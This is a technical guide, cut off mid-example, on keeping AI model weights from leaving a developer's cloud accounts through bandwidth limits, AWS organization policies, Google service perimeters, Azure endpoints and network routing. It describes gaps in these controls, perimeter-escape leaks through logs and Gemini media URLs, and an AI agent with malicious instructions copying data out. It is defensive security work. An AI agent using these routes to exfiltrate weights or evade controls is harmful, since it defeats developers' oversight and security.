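At 1 gigabit per second, a theft that starts in the evening can finish before the security team arrives in the morning. At 100 megabits, the team has most of two days, or one long night if the thief compresses the weights first. The limit only delays the theft, so someone has to be watching during the delay. A patient thief can also send data well below the limit. At 5 megabits per second, a twentieth of the lower limit, the full transfer takes 37 days, and an alarm that responds only to sudden bursts may never go off. To detect such a slow transfer, the developer has to add up how much each machine and identity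 has sent over weeks.

The limit has to apply to the total across all exits. If each of 100 machines may send 100 megabits per second, together they can send 10 gigabits per second, which is enough to copy out the weights in 27 minutes.

The slow boundary also can't sit between the training cluster and the weights bucket, because saving a 2-terabyte checkpoint in one minute takes about 267 gigabits per second. Evaluation machines need fast access too, since loading a model across the slow boundary would take 44 hours. The boundary therefore has to surround the training, weights and evaluation accounts together. This makes it harder to copy the weights out of those accounts, but it doesn't stop an intruder in the evaluation account from reading them.

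Most legitimate traffic out of the area is small. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 megabits per second is enough for about three million tokens every second. The exception is the transfer of a finished model to the machines that will serve customers, which looks the same as a theft. A developer that won't wait two days for that transfer must build a faster path, and the approval for using that path then matters more than the limit everywhere else.

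### Copies inside the provider's storage service

This arithmetic applies only if the weights leave through the developer's network, and a copy from one S3 bucket to another can bypass it. According to AWS's documentation, a copy request names an existing file and a destination, and S3 moves the data itself and returns a short confirmation. Very large files take several requests, one for each part, but their contents still never pass through the caller's machine. A bandwidth meter on the developer's network would record a few kilobytes of requests while S3 copied 2 terabytes.

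AWS offers two other features with the same result:

S3 replication copies new files from one bucket to another, which may be in a different account or region. The customer sets a rule on the source bucket, and S3 then copies the files in the background under a role the customer supplies. The rule keeps working after the person who created it has logged out or left the company.

**Shared snapshots.** A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual disk, which the provider keeps in its own storage. The owner can give another account permission to use it, and that account can then create a disk with the same contents. Snapshots matter here if training or evaluation machines keep checkpoints on attached disks. Sharing a snapshot only changes its permissions, so no data moves at that moment.

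Google Cloud and Azure can also copy files between storage locations without passing the contents through the customer's machines. Azure can replicate files to a storage account under a different Entra tenant. This replication is off by default for storage accounts created since December 2023, but an administrator can turn it on.

This design uses permissions to stop such copies. The principal that makes a copy in S3 must be able to read the source and write to the destination, and the evaluation role can write only to its own account's results bucket. Anthropic addresses the same problem with a rule against writing weights to storage outside its perimeter, which it enforces through the cloud's own policies. A rule about where requests come from is less useful, because a copy request from a machine inside the approved network meets the condition whatever the destination.

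The key account covers a case that the roles don't, in which an administrator of the weights account sets up replication and supplies a new role for it. S3 can't decrypt the files for that role unless the key's policy allows it, and the administrator doesn't control the account that holds that policy. Similarly, if the owner of a disk encrypted it with a customer-managed key, an account that receives a snapshot needs permission to use that key before it can read the copy. If the owner used AWS's default key for disks, they can't share the snapshot with another account.

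The developer should also reserve three permissions for a reviewed process: changing a bucket's policy, changing its replication rules and sharing snapshots. Ordinary administrators rarely need any of them.

To detect copying of the weights, the developer needs records of requests to the storage service. AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, records changes to replication rules and snapshot permissions by default, but it records reads and copies of individual files only if the customer turns on that logging and pays for it. This logging can be expensive for a busy application, but a weights bucket receives relatively few requests, nearly all from a handful of known roles. The records go to the log account, which the administrators whose actions they cover cannot access.

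## AWS organization policies: what they can and cannot enforce

The roles, bucket policies and key policies in the worked design each belong to one account, whose administrators can usually rewrite them. Organization policies are set above the account level, so the account's administrators can't remove them. Two kinds limit requests. Service control policies (SCPs) limit what the organization's own principals can do. Resource control policies (RCPs), which AWS (2024) introduced in November 2024, limit what anyone can do to the organization's resources.

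### How AWS decides a request

AWS refuses a request unless a policy allows it, and neither an SCP nor an RCP can grant that permission. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an administrator with full rights inside an account still can't take an action that an SCP blocks. A user with no permissions still has none under an SCP that allows everything.

Administrators can group an organization's accounts into organizational units, which can be nested five deep under the root. They can attach an SCP at any level, and an account can use a service only if the SCPs at every level from the root down to the account allow it. By default, AWS attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess at every level, so SCPs initially block nothing. If someone removes that policy from a unit without replacing it, SCPs block every action by every account in the unit.

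When several SCPs are attached at the same level, a service is allowed there if any of them allows it. In one scenario in AWS's *SCP evaluation*, one SCP at the root allows the permissions service and rented machines, another allows S3 and monitoring, and the accounts below can use all four services. A narrow list of allowed services therefore restricts nothing while FullAWSAccess is attached at the same level. Denials are easier to reason about, because a denial at any level overrides any allow statement. In another scenario, the root denies S3 and a test unit allows only S3, so the account in that unit can do nothing.

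AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the result in terms of sets. Let "identity" be the requests that the caller's own policies allow, "resource" the requests that the resource's policy allows, and "denied" the requests that any applicable policy explicitly denies. Then:

Within one account: allowed = (identity ∪ resource) ∩ SCP ∩ RCP − denied

Between accounts: allowed = identity ∩ resource ∩ caller's SCP ∩ owner's RCP − denied

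The SCP term is the intersection of what SCPs allow at the root, at each organizational unit on the path to the account, and at the account itself. The RCP term removes nothing, because AWS attaches a default RCP that allows everything and, as AWS (2025) notes, customers can't detach it. The RCPs that customers write take effect through the "denied" term.

The formula for one account has exceptions. An encryption key's policy must allow the caller to use the key, and a role's trust policy must allow the caller to assume the role, even when the caller's own policy grants that access. Other exceptions make access easier. A permissions boundary caps what a single user or role can do, and a session policy caps a single login session. These caps don't limit a grant from a bucket policy in the same account that names a user or a particular role session directly, unless they explicitly deny the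 access. They do limit a grant to the role as a whole. SCPs and RCPs apply in all these cases, so they are a good place for the most important limits.

### Sharing a weights bucket with an outsider

Suppose the developer has not yet moved its checkpoints to a weights account, so the training account still owns the bucket that holds them. An SCP on the training account denies `s3:PutBucketPolicy`, the permission to change a bucket's policy, to everyone except a deployment role that applies reviewed changes.

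An administrator with full rights in the training account tries to add a line to the bucket's policy that would let an outside account read the bucket. The administrator's own policy allows the change, but the SCP denies it, so AWS refuses the request. The SCP denies the action regardless of what the new line contains, so it would also have blocked a harmless correction.

Suppose the bucket policy already gives an outside account access, because someone added that line before the SCP existed or a reviewer missed it. When a person in the outside account asks to read a checkpoint, AWS evaluates the request once for each account. The outside account's policies, which the developer doesn't control, allow it, and so does the training account's bucket policy. The SCP limits only principals in the developer's accounts, so it doesn't apply to this caller, and S3 serves the checkpoint.

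To close the gap, the developer attaches to the training account an RCP that denies S3 requests from callers outside the organization. According to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*, such a policy covers the bucket even when the caller is outside the organization. AWS checks the RCP when it evaluates the bucket owner's permissions, and the RCP's denial overrides the grant in the bucket policy.

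The SCP is still useful once the RCP is in place. An RCP of this kind admits everyone in the organization, so without the SCP, an administrator could edit the bucket policy and open the weights to the whole research staff. The RCP also has no effect on buckets the developer doesn't own, so the developer needs an SCP to stop a training program from copying a checkpoint into an outsider's bucket.

| Attempt | Caller belongs to | Target bucket belongs to | Organization policy that can block it |
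|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator shares the bucket | Developer | Developer | SCP or RCP |
| Outsider reads the bucket | Outsider | Developer | RCP |
| Training program writes to an outsider's bucket | Developer | Outsider | SCP |
| Outsider's credentials, used inside the training network, write to the outsider's bucket | Outsider | Outsider | Neither; needs an endpoint policy |

### Policies for accounts, logs and storage

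Each policy below is a single statement, shown without the few lines of wrapping that AWS requires. Names such as `o-example` and `vpc-training` are placeholders for real identifiers.

An account that leaves the organization also leaves its SCPs and RCPs behind. This SCP prevents that:

```
{
  "Sid": "StayInOrganization",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["account:CloseAccount", "organizations:LeaveOrganization"],
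  "Resource": "*"
}
```

AWS now attaches an SCP with these two denials to the root of any organization that a customer creates in the web console after July 10, 2026. Customers who have older organizations, or who create one through the programming interface, have to add it themselves. AWS has also released a new version of its service to a limited number of customers, in which AWS writes the organization policies. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* includes a statement called "BlockOrgEscape" that customers can't change. The statement also denies accepting an invitation from another organization, because accepting one can transfer an account directly between organizations, as a post on the AWS Cloud Operations Blog describes.

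The next SCP keeps CloudTrail running:

```
{
  "Sid": "KeepAuditLog",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
    "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
    "cloudtrail:UpdateTrail",
    "cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/log-admin"
    }
  }
}
```

The last two actions are easy to forget. An intruder could use `UpdateTrail` to send the records to a different bucket, or `PutEventSelectors` to stop recording individual file reads while the log appeared to work normally. The condition exempts one role in one account.

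For storage, the developer can write the three parts of AWS's perimeter formula (trusted identity, trusted resource, expected network) as conditions. An RCP covers identity:

```
{
  "Sid": "KnownCallers",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {"aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-example"},
    "BoolIfExists": {"aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false"}
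  }
}
```

The denial applies only when both conditions hold, so it blocks callers that are outside the organization and are not AWS services. Many teams leave out the second condition at first. Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service*, a security vendor's guide, warns that CloudTrail and similar services don't carry an organization's identifier, so a rule without that condition also stops AWS from delivering audit logs to the customer's own bucket.

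Admitting every AWS service creates a smaller gap, because an outsider might set up a service in their own account to reach the developer's bucket. AWS's managed RCP addresses this with a further statement that denies requests a service makes for an account in another organization. But the managed RCP's rule on callers covers only requests that carry a caller's identity, so a bucket opened to anonymous readers stays open. The statement above blocks anonymous readers too, because an `IfExists` condition counts as met when the information is missing.

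On the weights account, the developer can also keep out its own research staff by replacing the organization's identifier in the RCP with a list of the few roles that should have access. If an administrator of that account then added a new reader to the bucket policy, the RCP would still deny that reader.

A further RCP on the weights account covers the network. It has the same first five lines, apart from its name, and this condition:

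```
"Condition": {
  "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
    "aws:SourceVpc": ["vpc-training", "vpc-evaluation"]
  },
  "BoolIfExists": {
    "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false",
    "aws:ViaAWSService": "false"
  }
}
```

Stolen credentials then fail on a computer outside those two virtual networks. The last line exempts requests that an AWS service sends to S3 on a user's behalf. A bucket policy can contain the same rule, but the account's administrators could remove it. Datadog, a monitoring company, reports that most organizations apply such limits resource by resource. Each new bucket then lacks the limits until someone adds them. Since June 2026, AWS has also let customers use RCPs to limit web console sign-in to expected networks (AWS, 2026).

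The condition on resources belongs in an SCP, because it has to follow the developer's principals to other people's buckets:

```
{
  "Sid": "KnownBuckets",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:PutObject", "s3:ReplicateObject"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {"aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-example"}
  }
}
```

It also blocks the internal S3 copies that bypass a bandwidth limit. Some AWS services keep files in buckets that Amazon owns, so a version that also denied reads would need exceptions for those buckets.

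### What these policies can't reach

SCPs don't limit principals in the management account, and RCPs don't protect resources there. Anyone who controls that account can also detach the policies from all the other accounts, so it needs separate protection. If someone turns SCPs off for the organization, even briefly, AWS restores only the default policy that allows everything when they are turned back on, and administrators must reattach the rest by hand.

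AWS's descriptions conflict on whether SCPs restrict the root user, the original login of an account. The Cloud Operations Blog describes root credentials as capable of bypassing SCPs, but according to the SCP documentation, SCPs restrict the root user of every account except the management account. The documentation is the more reliable source. AWS also no longer gives new member accounts root credentials by default.

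Neither SCPs nor RCPs restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to work inside a customer's account. Native gives AWS Backup as an example of a service that relies on them heavily. A person can't assume such a role directly but may be able to configure the service that uses it, so the SCP has to block that configuration. RCPs also don't apply to the encryption keys that AWS manages for its customers, which is another reason to encrypt weights with a customer-managed key.

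RCPs cover only some services. At launch they covered five, including S3 and the key service KMS. Native counted 44 in August 2026, and the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's list had 62 by October. Amazon's rented machines (EC2), their disks, the FSx file systems and the AI services SageMaker and Bedrock were still missing. So in the worked design, an RCP can protect the archive bucket and its key but not the fast file system that holds the newest checkpoints. An RCP can also protect encrypted disk snapshots indirectly, by denying outsiders use of the encryption key.

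When AWS extends RCP support to another service, existing RCPs don't automatically cover it. A statement for `s3:*` still covers only S3, so someone has to notice the change and write a statement for the new service.

The policies also have size limits. AWS (2026) doubled the main limits for SCPs on May 15, but RCPs are still much smaller.

| Limit | SCP | RCP | Declarative policy |
|---|---|---|---|
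| Characters per policy | 10,240 | 5,120 | 10,000 |
| Policies attached to one root, unit or account | 10 | 5, including the default | 10 |
| Policies in one organization | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Most of these figures come from the AWS quota page. The total for RCPs comes from a newer edition, in which AWS raised it from 1,000. Policies that an account inherits from higher levels don't count against its own limit. A role's full identifier is about 55 characters long, so a list of roughly 85 exempted roles fills an RCP.

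The most important gap is that the policies cannot prevent misuse of permissions they rightly allow. If an intruder changes the test program in the evaluation account, the program's requests still come from the permitted role and network and are for permitted files, so no policy blocks them. The developer has to rely on code review, bandwidth limits and someone who reads the logs.

### Declarative policies

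An SCP that keeps virtual networks off the internet has to list every action that could open a connection, and it needs revising when AWS adds another. A declarative policy specifies the required setting and the service enforces it, so the setting can hold even when a service-linked role makes the request. Native describes declarative policies as directly enforcing a desired configuration on services such as EC2. It recommends considering them where RCPs have no coverage, but not as a substitute for RCPs.

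The settings apply to rented machines, their disks and virtual networks. One setting blocks traffic through internet gateways, which connect virtual networks to the internet, in every account the policy covers. A research administrator with full control over routes could still add a route to a gateway, but it would carry no traffic. Private connections to other networks would still work, and one of them might lead to the internet.

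Another declarative policy setting stops accounts from making disk snapshots public. It doesn't stop them from sharing a snapshot with a specific outside account, so the RCP on the encryption key is still necessary. A declarative policy can enforce only the settings AWS has built for it, whereas an SCP can deny nearly any action.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud's organization policies are closer to declarative policies than to SCPs. Each one constrains how projects may configure their resources, for example by forbidding public storage buckets or machines with internet addresses. Projects inherit these constraints from the organization and its folders, but a setting lower in the tree can override many of them, unlike a denial in an AWS policy. Changing a constraint requires a separate administrator role that project owners don't normally have. One constraint limits permission grants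 to identities from approved organizations. In the bucket example, it would stop the administrator from sharing the bucket, but an existing grant would generally keep working. A Google customer would use a service perimeter to stop the outsider's read. Google's nearest match for an SCP is a principal access boundary, which limits which resources a set of principals can reach.

Azure Policy checks the properties of resources when someone creates or changes them through the control plane. A customer assigns a policy to a management group, and the subscriptions below inherit it. The policy can block a change, record it as non-compliant, or correct the setting automatically. For example, it could block any storage account that accepts traffic from public networks. An existing storage account that breaks the rule keeps running, and Azure marks it as non-compliant until someone fixes it. Azure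 Policy does not control whether an outsider can read a file, because the storage account's own permissions and network rules do that. Azure grants permission to act through a separate system of role assignments. Exemptions from an Azure policy can have an expiry date, which is more convenient than anything in an SCP.

### Testing and exceptions

Researchers can reasonably object that limits like these break their work. An experiment may need a new service, an outside dataset or a collaborator's bucket, and the person who hits the error can't fix it because the policy is set above their account in the organization. AWS's *Resource control policy examples* warns that policies built on denials can unintentionally block services unless the customer adds exceptions.

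AWS recommends introducing these policies in stages and strongly advises against attaching one to the root without thorough testing. To introduce an SCP, the customer creates a separate organizational unit and moves accounts into it one or a few at a time. An RCP can start on individual test accounts and then be applied at higher levels of the organization. Before each step, administrators can check which services an account has used recently and which buckets it already shares with outsiders. Afterwards, they search the audit log for requests that AWS denied.

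Recent usage doesn't show actions that people rarely take. For example, the role that restores a checkpoint after a file system fails might go unused for months. If a new network rule blocks that role, nobody will find out until a training run has stopped. Policy tests should therefore include the restore and any other emergency procedure that depends on storage.

Some exceptions will remain after testing. Since November 2024, AWS (2024) has let customers exempt named principals and resources from the ready-made controls in Control Tower, its service for governing many accounts. A narrow exception covers one role, one action and one bucket. Moving the whole account to a unit without the policy is quicker, but it exempts everyone in the account, usually from all the old unit's other limits too. On its blog, AWS recommends such a unit only for accounts about to leave the organization, with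 a written justification, approval from security staff and a time limit.

Exceptions in SCPs and RCPs do not expire automatically. The developer can add a statement that applies the denial to the exempted role after a chosen date, so that the exception lapses unless someone renews it. Without this, an exception for a two-week experiment can remain in place long after the experiment has ended and its purpose has been forgotten.

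Each exempted role is also another target for an intruder. If a policy exempts any role called `data-import`, in any account, then anyone who can create a role with that name can use the exemption, and the same is true of anyone who can tag a role if the policy exempts roles by tag. AWS's managed policies guard against this by preventing customers from creating, changing or tagging roles under a reserved path. Only one AWS management role is exempt. A developer that exempts roles needs to protect them in the same way. It also needs to keep the list short, because once the list nears the RCP's size limit, the easiest way to make room is to use a wildcard that also exempts roles nobody has reviewed.

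## Google Cloud's service perimeters and private endpoints

A training machine with no internet access can still send data to a stranger's bucket if it can reach the provider's storage service. Cloudonaut's *Does your VPC endpoint allow access to half of the Internet?* points out that the default endpoint policy on AWS covers any bucket, whoever owns it, so the owner only has to permit the access. Ordinary firewall rules don't help much, because the company's own bucket and the stranger's share the same network addresses.

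Permissions can also fail to stop staff from copying data outside the company. The security company Praetorian considered a Google Cloud rule that lets staff read and write only in their employer's bucket. The rule fails if an outsider opens a bucket to uploads from everyone, because staff don't need their employer's permission to write there.

Google Cloud customers can use VPC Service Controls to put a service perimeter around a group of projects. Despite its name, the product applies to requests to Google's services and doesn't require a virtual network.

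### How a perimeter works

The customer chooses which projects belong to the perimeter and which services, such as Cloud Storage, it restricts. Projects inside the perimeter can send requests to each other, although the caller still needs ordinary permission. Google Cloud refuses any request to a restricted service that crosses the perimeter, even when the caller has valid credentials and full permission. This check is independent of the permission system, so a bucket that someone makes public by mistake stays closed to outsiders.

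To separate the training, weights and evaluation projects from one another, the developer needs more than one perimeter. Google Cloud's *Allow access to protected resources from an internal IP address* gives an example in which one perimeter surrounds a network, another surrounds a bucket, and rules let only one of the network's two machines reach the bucket.

Customers write exceptions as ingress and egress rules. Suppose the developer serves its product from a project outside the perimeter, and a release program there has to fetch finished models from the weights project. This ingress rule allows it:

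```
- ingressFrom:
    identities:
    - serviceAccount:release@serving-example.iam.gserviceaccount.com
    sources:
    - resource: projects/222222222222
  ingressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: storage.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - method: google.storage.objects.get
    resources:
    - projects/111111111111
  title: Release finished models
```

The first half of the rule specifies the caller and the project whose network the request must come from. The second half specifies the service, the operation and the project that holds the weights. The rule doesn't allow the program to write anything, and the program still needs separate permission to read the bucket.

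An ingress rule allows the weights to leave the perimeter, because Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules* defines both terms by the direction of the request, regardless of which way the data moves. A reviewer who checks only the egress rules for ways out would miss this one.

| Request | Rules it needs |
|---|---|
| A machine inside reads a checkpoint inside | None |
| A laptop outside downloads a checkpoint | Ingress |
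| A machine inside copies a checkpoint to a bucket outside | Egress |
| A laptop outside orders that same copy | Ingress and egress |
| A machine in perimeter A copies files both ways between buckets in A and B | Egress from A, egress from B and ingress to B |

### A stolen credential and a personal project

Suppose a thief steals a key for the evaluation program's identity and uses it on a laptop at home. The key is valid and the program is allowed to read released checkpoints, so the permission check passes. But the request comes from the internet and no ingress rule allows it, so Google refuses it. Renting a machine in the thief's own Google Cloud project doesn't help, because that project's network is also outside the perimeter. The key does work on a machine inside the perimeter, so an intruder who controls an evaluation machine can still read the checkpoints there.

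A service perimeter protects less when staff work from outside it. Google's web console counts as outside, so a perimeter around Cloud Storage also blocks the console's storage page until the customer makes an exception. If the exception admits certain users from any network, anyone who steals one of their logins can get in from anywhere. An exception limited to office IP addresses or managed devices is safer.

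Signed URLs, which are links that carry their creator's permission to fetch a file, need similar care. Google checks the perimeter's rules against the identity that signed the link, not the person who opens it. A rule that allows an identity from any network therefore also allows anyone who holds a link signed by that identity.

The insider's case is different because the request starts inside the perimeter. A researcher who is allowed to read a checkpoint uses an evaluation machine to try to copy it to a bucket in a personal project. The researcher has already set that bucket to accept files from the work login, so the permission checks pass at both ends. The firewall allows the connection because evaluation machines routinely use Cloud Storage. Google refuses the copy because the destination is outside the perimeter and no egress rule allows it. Signing in with a personal login on the same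 machine doesn't change the result.

*Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails* (Bhangale, 2026) describes an AI agent with valid credentials and malicious instructions making the same kind of copy. Google now lets customers name individual agents in ingress and egress rules, so a developer can cut off one agent without affecting the others.

Bhangale also describes a perimeter stopping an agent from sending data to an outside webhook, a web address that accepts data from programs. A perimeter around Google's agent platform does block its public internet access. But according to Google Cloud, perimeters don't block access to other companies' services on the internet, so a program on a rented machine with an internet route could still upload a checkpoint to an ordinary website. Routes and firewall rules have to prevent that.

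### Endpoint policies on AWS

On AWS, a customer builds the equivalent of Google's perimeter from organization policies and policies on the endpoints in each virtual network, because no single AWS feature provides it.

AWS's default endpoint policy would allow the researcher's copy to reach any bucket that accepted their corporate credentials. AWS also describes this risk, giving the example of a developer who configures a bucket in a personal account to accept corporate credentials.

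In the worked design, evaluation machines need to read from the weights bucket and write to a results bucket. This policy limits their endpoint to those two uses:

```
{
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadCheckpoints",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::weights-example",
        "arn:aws:s3:::weights-example/*"
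      ],
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-example",
          "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-example"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "WriteResults",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::results-example/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-example",
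          "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-example"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

No statement allows writing to a personal bucket, so the copy fails. Personal credentials fail too, because they don't belong to the developer's organization. An "Allow" in an endpoint policy only sets the maximum access, and the caller still needs permission from the ordinary policies. A gateway endpoint accepts only `*` as the principal, so a developer who wants to admit a single role has to name that role in a condition.

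The policy checks each bucket's owner as well as its name. If an owner deletes a bucket, someone else may be able to create one with the same name, and a policy that checked only the name would then allow access to it.

These policies get longer as workloads need buckets that other companies own. Amazon's SageMaker service, for example, loads some ready-made models from an Amazon-owned bucket, and a partner's dataset may be in another company's account. AWS's sample endpoint policy grows from one statement to three when it adds one Amazon-owned bucket and one third-party bucket.

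Some AWS services don't support endpoint policies, and according to AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies*, endpoints for those services allow full access. A policy change also may not take effect for a few minutes, during which someone could continue copying files through the endpoint.

An endpoint policy does not stop a thief whose requests, made with stolen credentials, bypass the endpoint, so the bucket still needs its own network condition. AWS recommends `aws:VpceOrgID`, which admits requests through any endpoint the organization owns. The resource control policy for the weights account is stricter because it names the permitted virtual networks. But the same network identifier can exist in more than one AWS region, so AWS advises checking the region too.

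### Azure's public endpoint

Azure's private endpoints, which OpenAI used for its weights, don't give machines a path to outsiders' storage accounts. But each storage account also has a public endpoint, an address on the internet, and adding a private endpoint doesn't close it. Someone with stolen credentials can still use the public one unless the account's firewall settings block them.

To close the public endpoint, the customer has to set the account's public network access to "Disabled". Microsoft warns that tightening network access can cut applications off, and tells customers to set up the replacement path first. Cautious administrators will leave both endpoints open during the move, and may then forget to close the public one.

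Azure also has network security perimeters, which apply one set of rules to the public endpoints of several services. In enforced mode, Microsoft denies all public traffic to services in the perimeter by default. The perimeter's rules override a storage account's own firewall settings, which apply again if the account leaves the perimeter. Microsoft describes a company that had configured firewall rules, private endpoints and other controls separately on each path to a storage account, and had to revise them whenever another resource needed access. The company instead put the storage account in a perimeter with its key vault and log workspace.

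Azure's network security perimeters differ from Google's similarly named service perimeters in the researcher's case. Journey of the Geek's *Network Security Perimeters*, a practitioner's blog series, explains that Azure's perimeters control traffic through a service's public address but log traffic through a private endpoint without blocking it. An evaluation machine can therefore read a checkpoint through the private endpoint and then upload it to a personal storage account, if the machine has any route to that account. The developer has to block that route with outbound network rules.

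The developer must also limit who can create private endpoints. A researcher with that permission could connect the evaluation network to a storage account in another company's tenant if someone there approved the connection. Azure Policy can restrict new endpoints to approved destinations.

### Names that resolve to the public address

Programs contact a storage service by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates the name into an address. Private access depends on that translation or on the network routes to that address, and the details differ between clouds.

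With an S3 gateway endpoint, S3's hostname still resolves to Amazon's public addresses, and the route table sends the traffic to the endpoint. If an administrator adds a subnet without associating its route table with the endpoint, machines there can reach S3 only if they have a path to the internet. Requests over that path work normally but bypass the endpoint policy.

On Azure, the storage account's usual name has to resolve to the private endpoint's address inside the virtual network. If an administrator forgets to connect the network to the private DNS records, machines get the public address instead. Their requests then fail if public access is disabled, which reveals the mistake, but if public access is still enabled, the requests can succeed over the public path and the mistake can go unnoticed.

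Google offers two address ranges for private access to its services. The restricted range reaches only services that support perimeters, while the private range also reaches services that don't. The customer must create DNS records that direct Google's service names to the chosen range. Mistakes in this setup do less damage than on the other two clouds, because Google enforces the perimeter for restricted services whichever address a request uses. But machines that wrongly use the private range can still reach Google services that the perimeter can't control.

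A developer that needs one of those services can restrict the private range to a list of permitted services, which Google calls service patterns. Google Cloud's *Private Google Access with VPC Service Controls* warns that using the private range without such a list might allow data to leave. The feature became generally available in August 2026.

### What a perimeter leaves open

Google's perimeters covered more than 100 services by November 2024, but a perimeter can cover only a service's control plane. According to Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations*, the perimeter for Filestore, a shared file system, protects the interface for managing the file system, while machines on the same network can read and write files without a perimeter check. A developer that keeps its newest checkpoints on such a system has to rely on network rules and file permissions to protect them. Perimeters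 also don't restrict the creation of peering links between virtual networks.

Some supported services can still carry data out of a perimeter. Google acknowledges that a user of its monitoring service could send data out through alerts to an outside email address. When Google builds a customer's Cloud Run functions (small programs that it runs on demand), the build has unlimited internet access so that it can download packages. Google advises customers to let only trusted developers deploy these functions. That advice suits an office application better than a research environment where much of the staff writes code.

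A new perimeter doesn't necessarily end existing access. Message subscriptions created before the perimeter keep working in Google's Pub/Sub service, and caches can keep serving copies of formerly public files until those copies expire.

### Bridges, exceptions and dry runs

A perimeter bridge connects projects in different perimeters and gives both sides equal access. If a developer used one to let evaluators read checkpoints, the perimeters would also stop blocking writes to the weights project and requests from it to the evaluation project. Ingress and egress rules can permit only the reads, and Google says they can replace bridges.

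Rules accumulate, however, and a request needs to satisfy only one ingress rule to enter. Adding a narrow rule does nothing while an older, broader one remains. Some settings are also broader than they look:

- `ANY_SERVICE_ACCOUNT` admits programs from any organization, not just the customer's own.
- `ANY_IDENTITY` includes callers who haven't signed in. Google nevertheless suggests it as a workaround for several features, including the export of logs to Cloud Storage.
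- An egress rule ignores its list of permitted sources unless the customer also turns on a separate setting, `sourceRestriction`.

In these cases, ordinary permissions may be the only check left. In August 2026, Google began previewing a tool that looks for misconfigured perimeters. Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls release notes* list sensitive services outside any perimeter and unrestricted APIs inside one among the problems it looks for, but not old exceptions that nobody needs.

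Customers can test a perimeter in dry-run mode, in which Google logs the requests it would have refused but lets them through. Google suggests starting with no exceptions, adding those that legitimate work needs, and enforcing the perimeter once the logged violations stop. Someone has to judge whether each logged request is legitimate, because any unauthorized copying already under way will appear in the same log.

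A perimeter left in dry-run mode looks complete in the configuration but blocks nothing. Similarly, in Azure's transition mode, a storage account's old firewall settings can still admit traffic that no perimeter rule allows. Microsoft urges customers to move to enforced mode as soon as possible. An administrator on either cloud can test the perimeter by making a request that it should block, using a harmless file.

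### Data hidden in requests

Researchers and Google have also found ways through perimeters that customers had configured correctly. TrustOnCloud's *Exfiltrate data from your super-secure Google Cloud project* describes how data could leak through the logs of refused requests. Google recorded these refusals in both the outsider's project and the defender's, so data placed in a request could cross the boundary even though the request failed. Google did not classify this as a vulnerability, but since September 21, 2021 it has logged the refusals only in the defender's project.

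A second leak involved the service through which customers use Google's Gemini models. A request to Gemini could include the web address of an image or other media file. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), someone inside a perimeter could get sensitive data out by encoding it in that address. The weakness resembles the one in OpenAI's package service. Google disclosed the flaw in December 2024 and rated it medium severity. For customers who use VPC Service Controls, Google made the service return an error when a request contains a media file's web address, a fix that required no action from them.

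By then, Google had started paying outside researchers for such discoveries. In *Think Outside the Perimeter*, Winstead (2024) invited them to look for "perimeter escapes" and suggested combining several services to get data out.

Both leaks carried data inside the request, which limited how much could escape at a time. At an illustrative 2 kilobytes per request, extracting a 2-terabyte model would take a billion requests. Passwords, encryption keys and short descriptions of a training method would fit in a few requests.

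## Indirect routes between virtual networks: a worked example

Service perimeters and endpoint policies restrict requests made to the cloud provider's services, but connections between a developer's own machines depend on routes and firewall rules. Two networks with no direct link can still exchange data through a third network linked to both.

Suppose a developer on AWS has three virtual networks. Staff run experiments in the research network. The shared services network holds the package mirror, the build tools and the monitoring system. The weights network holds machines on which a small team loads unreleased models, so it is more like the earlier design's evaluation account than its weights account, which had no machines. The research and weights networks each have a peering link to shared services, because both need the package mirror, but there is no link between them.

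### Three route tables

In AWS's *How VPC peering connections work*, the owner of one network sends a peering request and the owner of the other accepts it. Each owner then adds a route to the other network's addresses by hand and changes any firewall rule that would block the traffic. The three networks end up with these routes, in which 10.1.0.0/16 means every address that begins with 10.1:

| Network | Destination | Where the packet goes |
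|---|---|---|
| Research | 10.1.0.0/16 | Stays in research |
| Research | 10.2.0.0/16 | Peering link to shared services |
| Shared services | 10.2.0.0/16 | Stays in shared services |
| Shared services | 10.1.0.0/16 | Peering link to research |
| Shared services | 10.3.0.0/16 | Peering link to weights |
| Weights | 10.3.0.0/16 | Stays in weights |
| Weights | 10.2.0.0/16 | Peering link to shared services |

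A research machine at 10.1.0.5 sends a packet to a weights machine at 10.3.0.9. The research table has no route for addresses that begin with 10.3, so AWS drops the packet. A research administrator could add such a route and point it at the peering link to shared services, but the packet would still not arrive, because AWS delivers packets over a peering link only to addresses in the network at the other end. Peering is therefore not transitive, meaning that links from A to B and from B to C don't let A reach C.

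The same rule applies to a peered network's connections to the outside. Research can't use shared services' internet gateway, S3 gateway endpoint, or VPN (an encrypted link to an outside network).

### A machine that passes requests on

Now suppose shared services contains a proxy at 10.2.0.20. A proxy is a program that accepts a request and makes it again on the caller's behalf.

1. The research machine connects to the proxy, from 10.1.0.5 to 10.2.0.20. The peering link between research and shared services carries this traffic.
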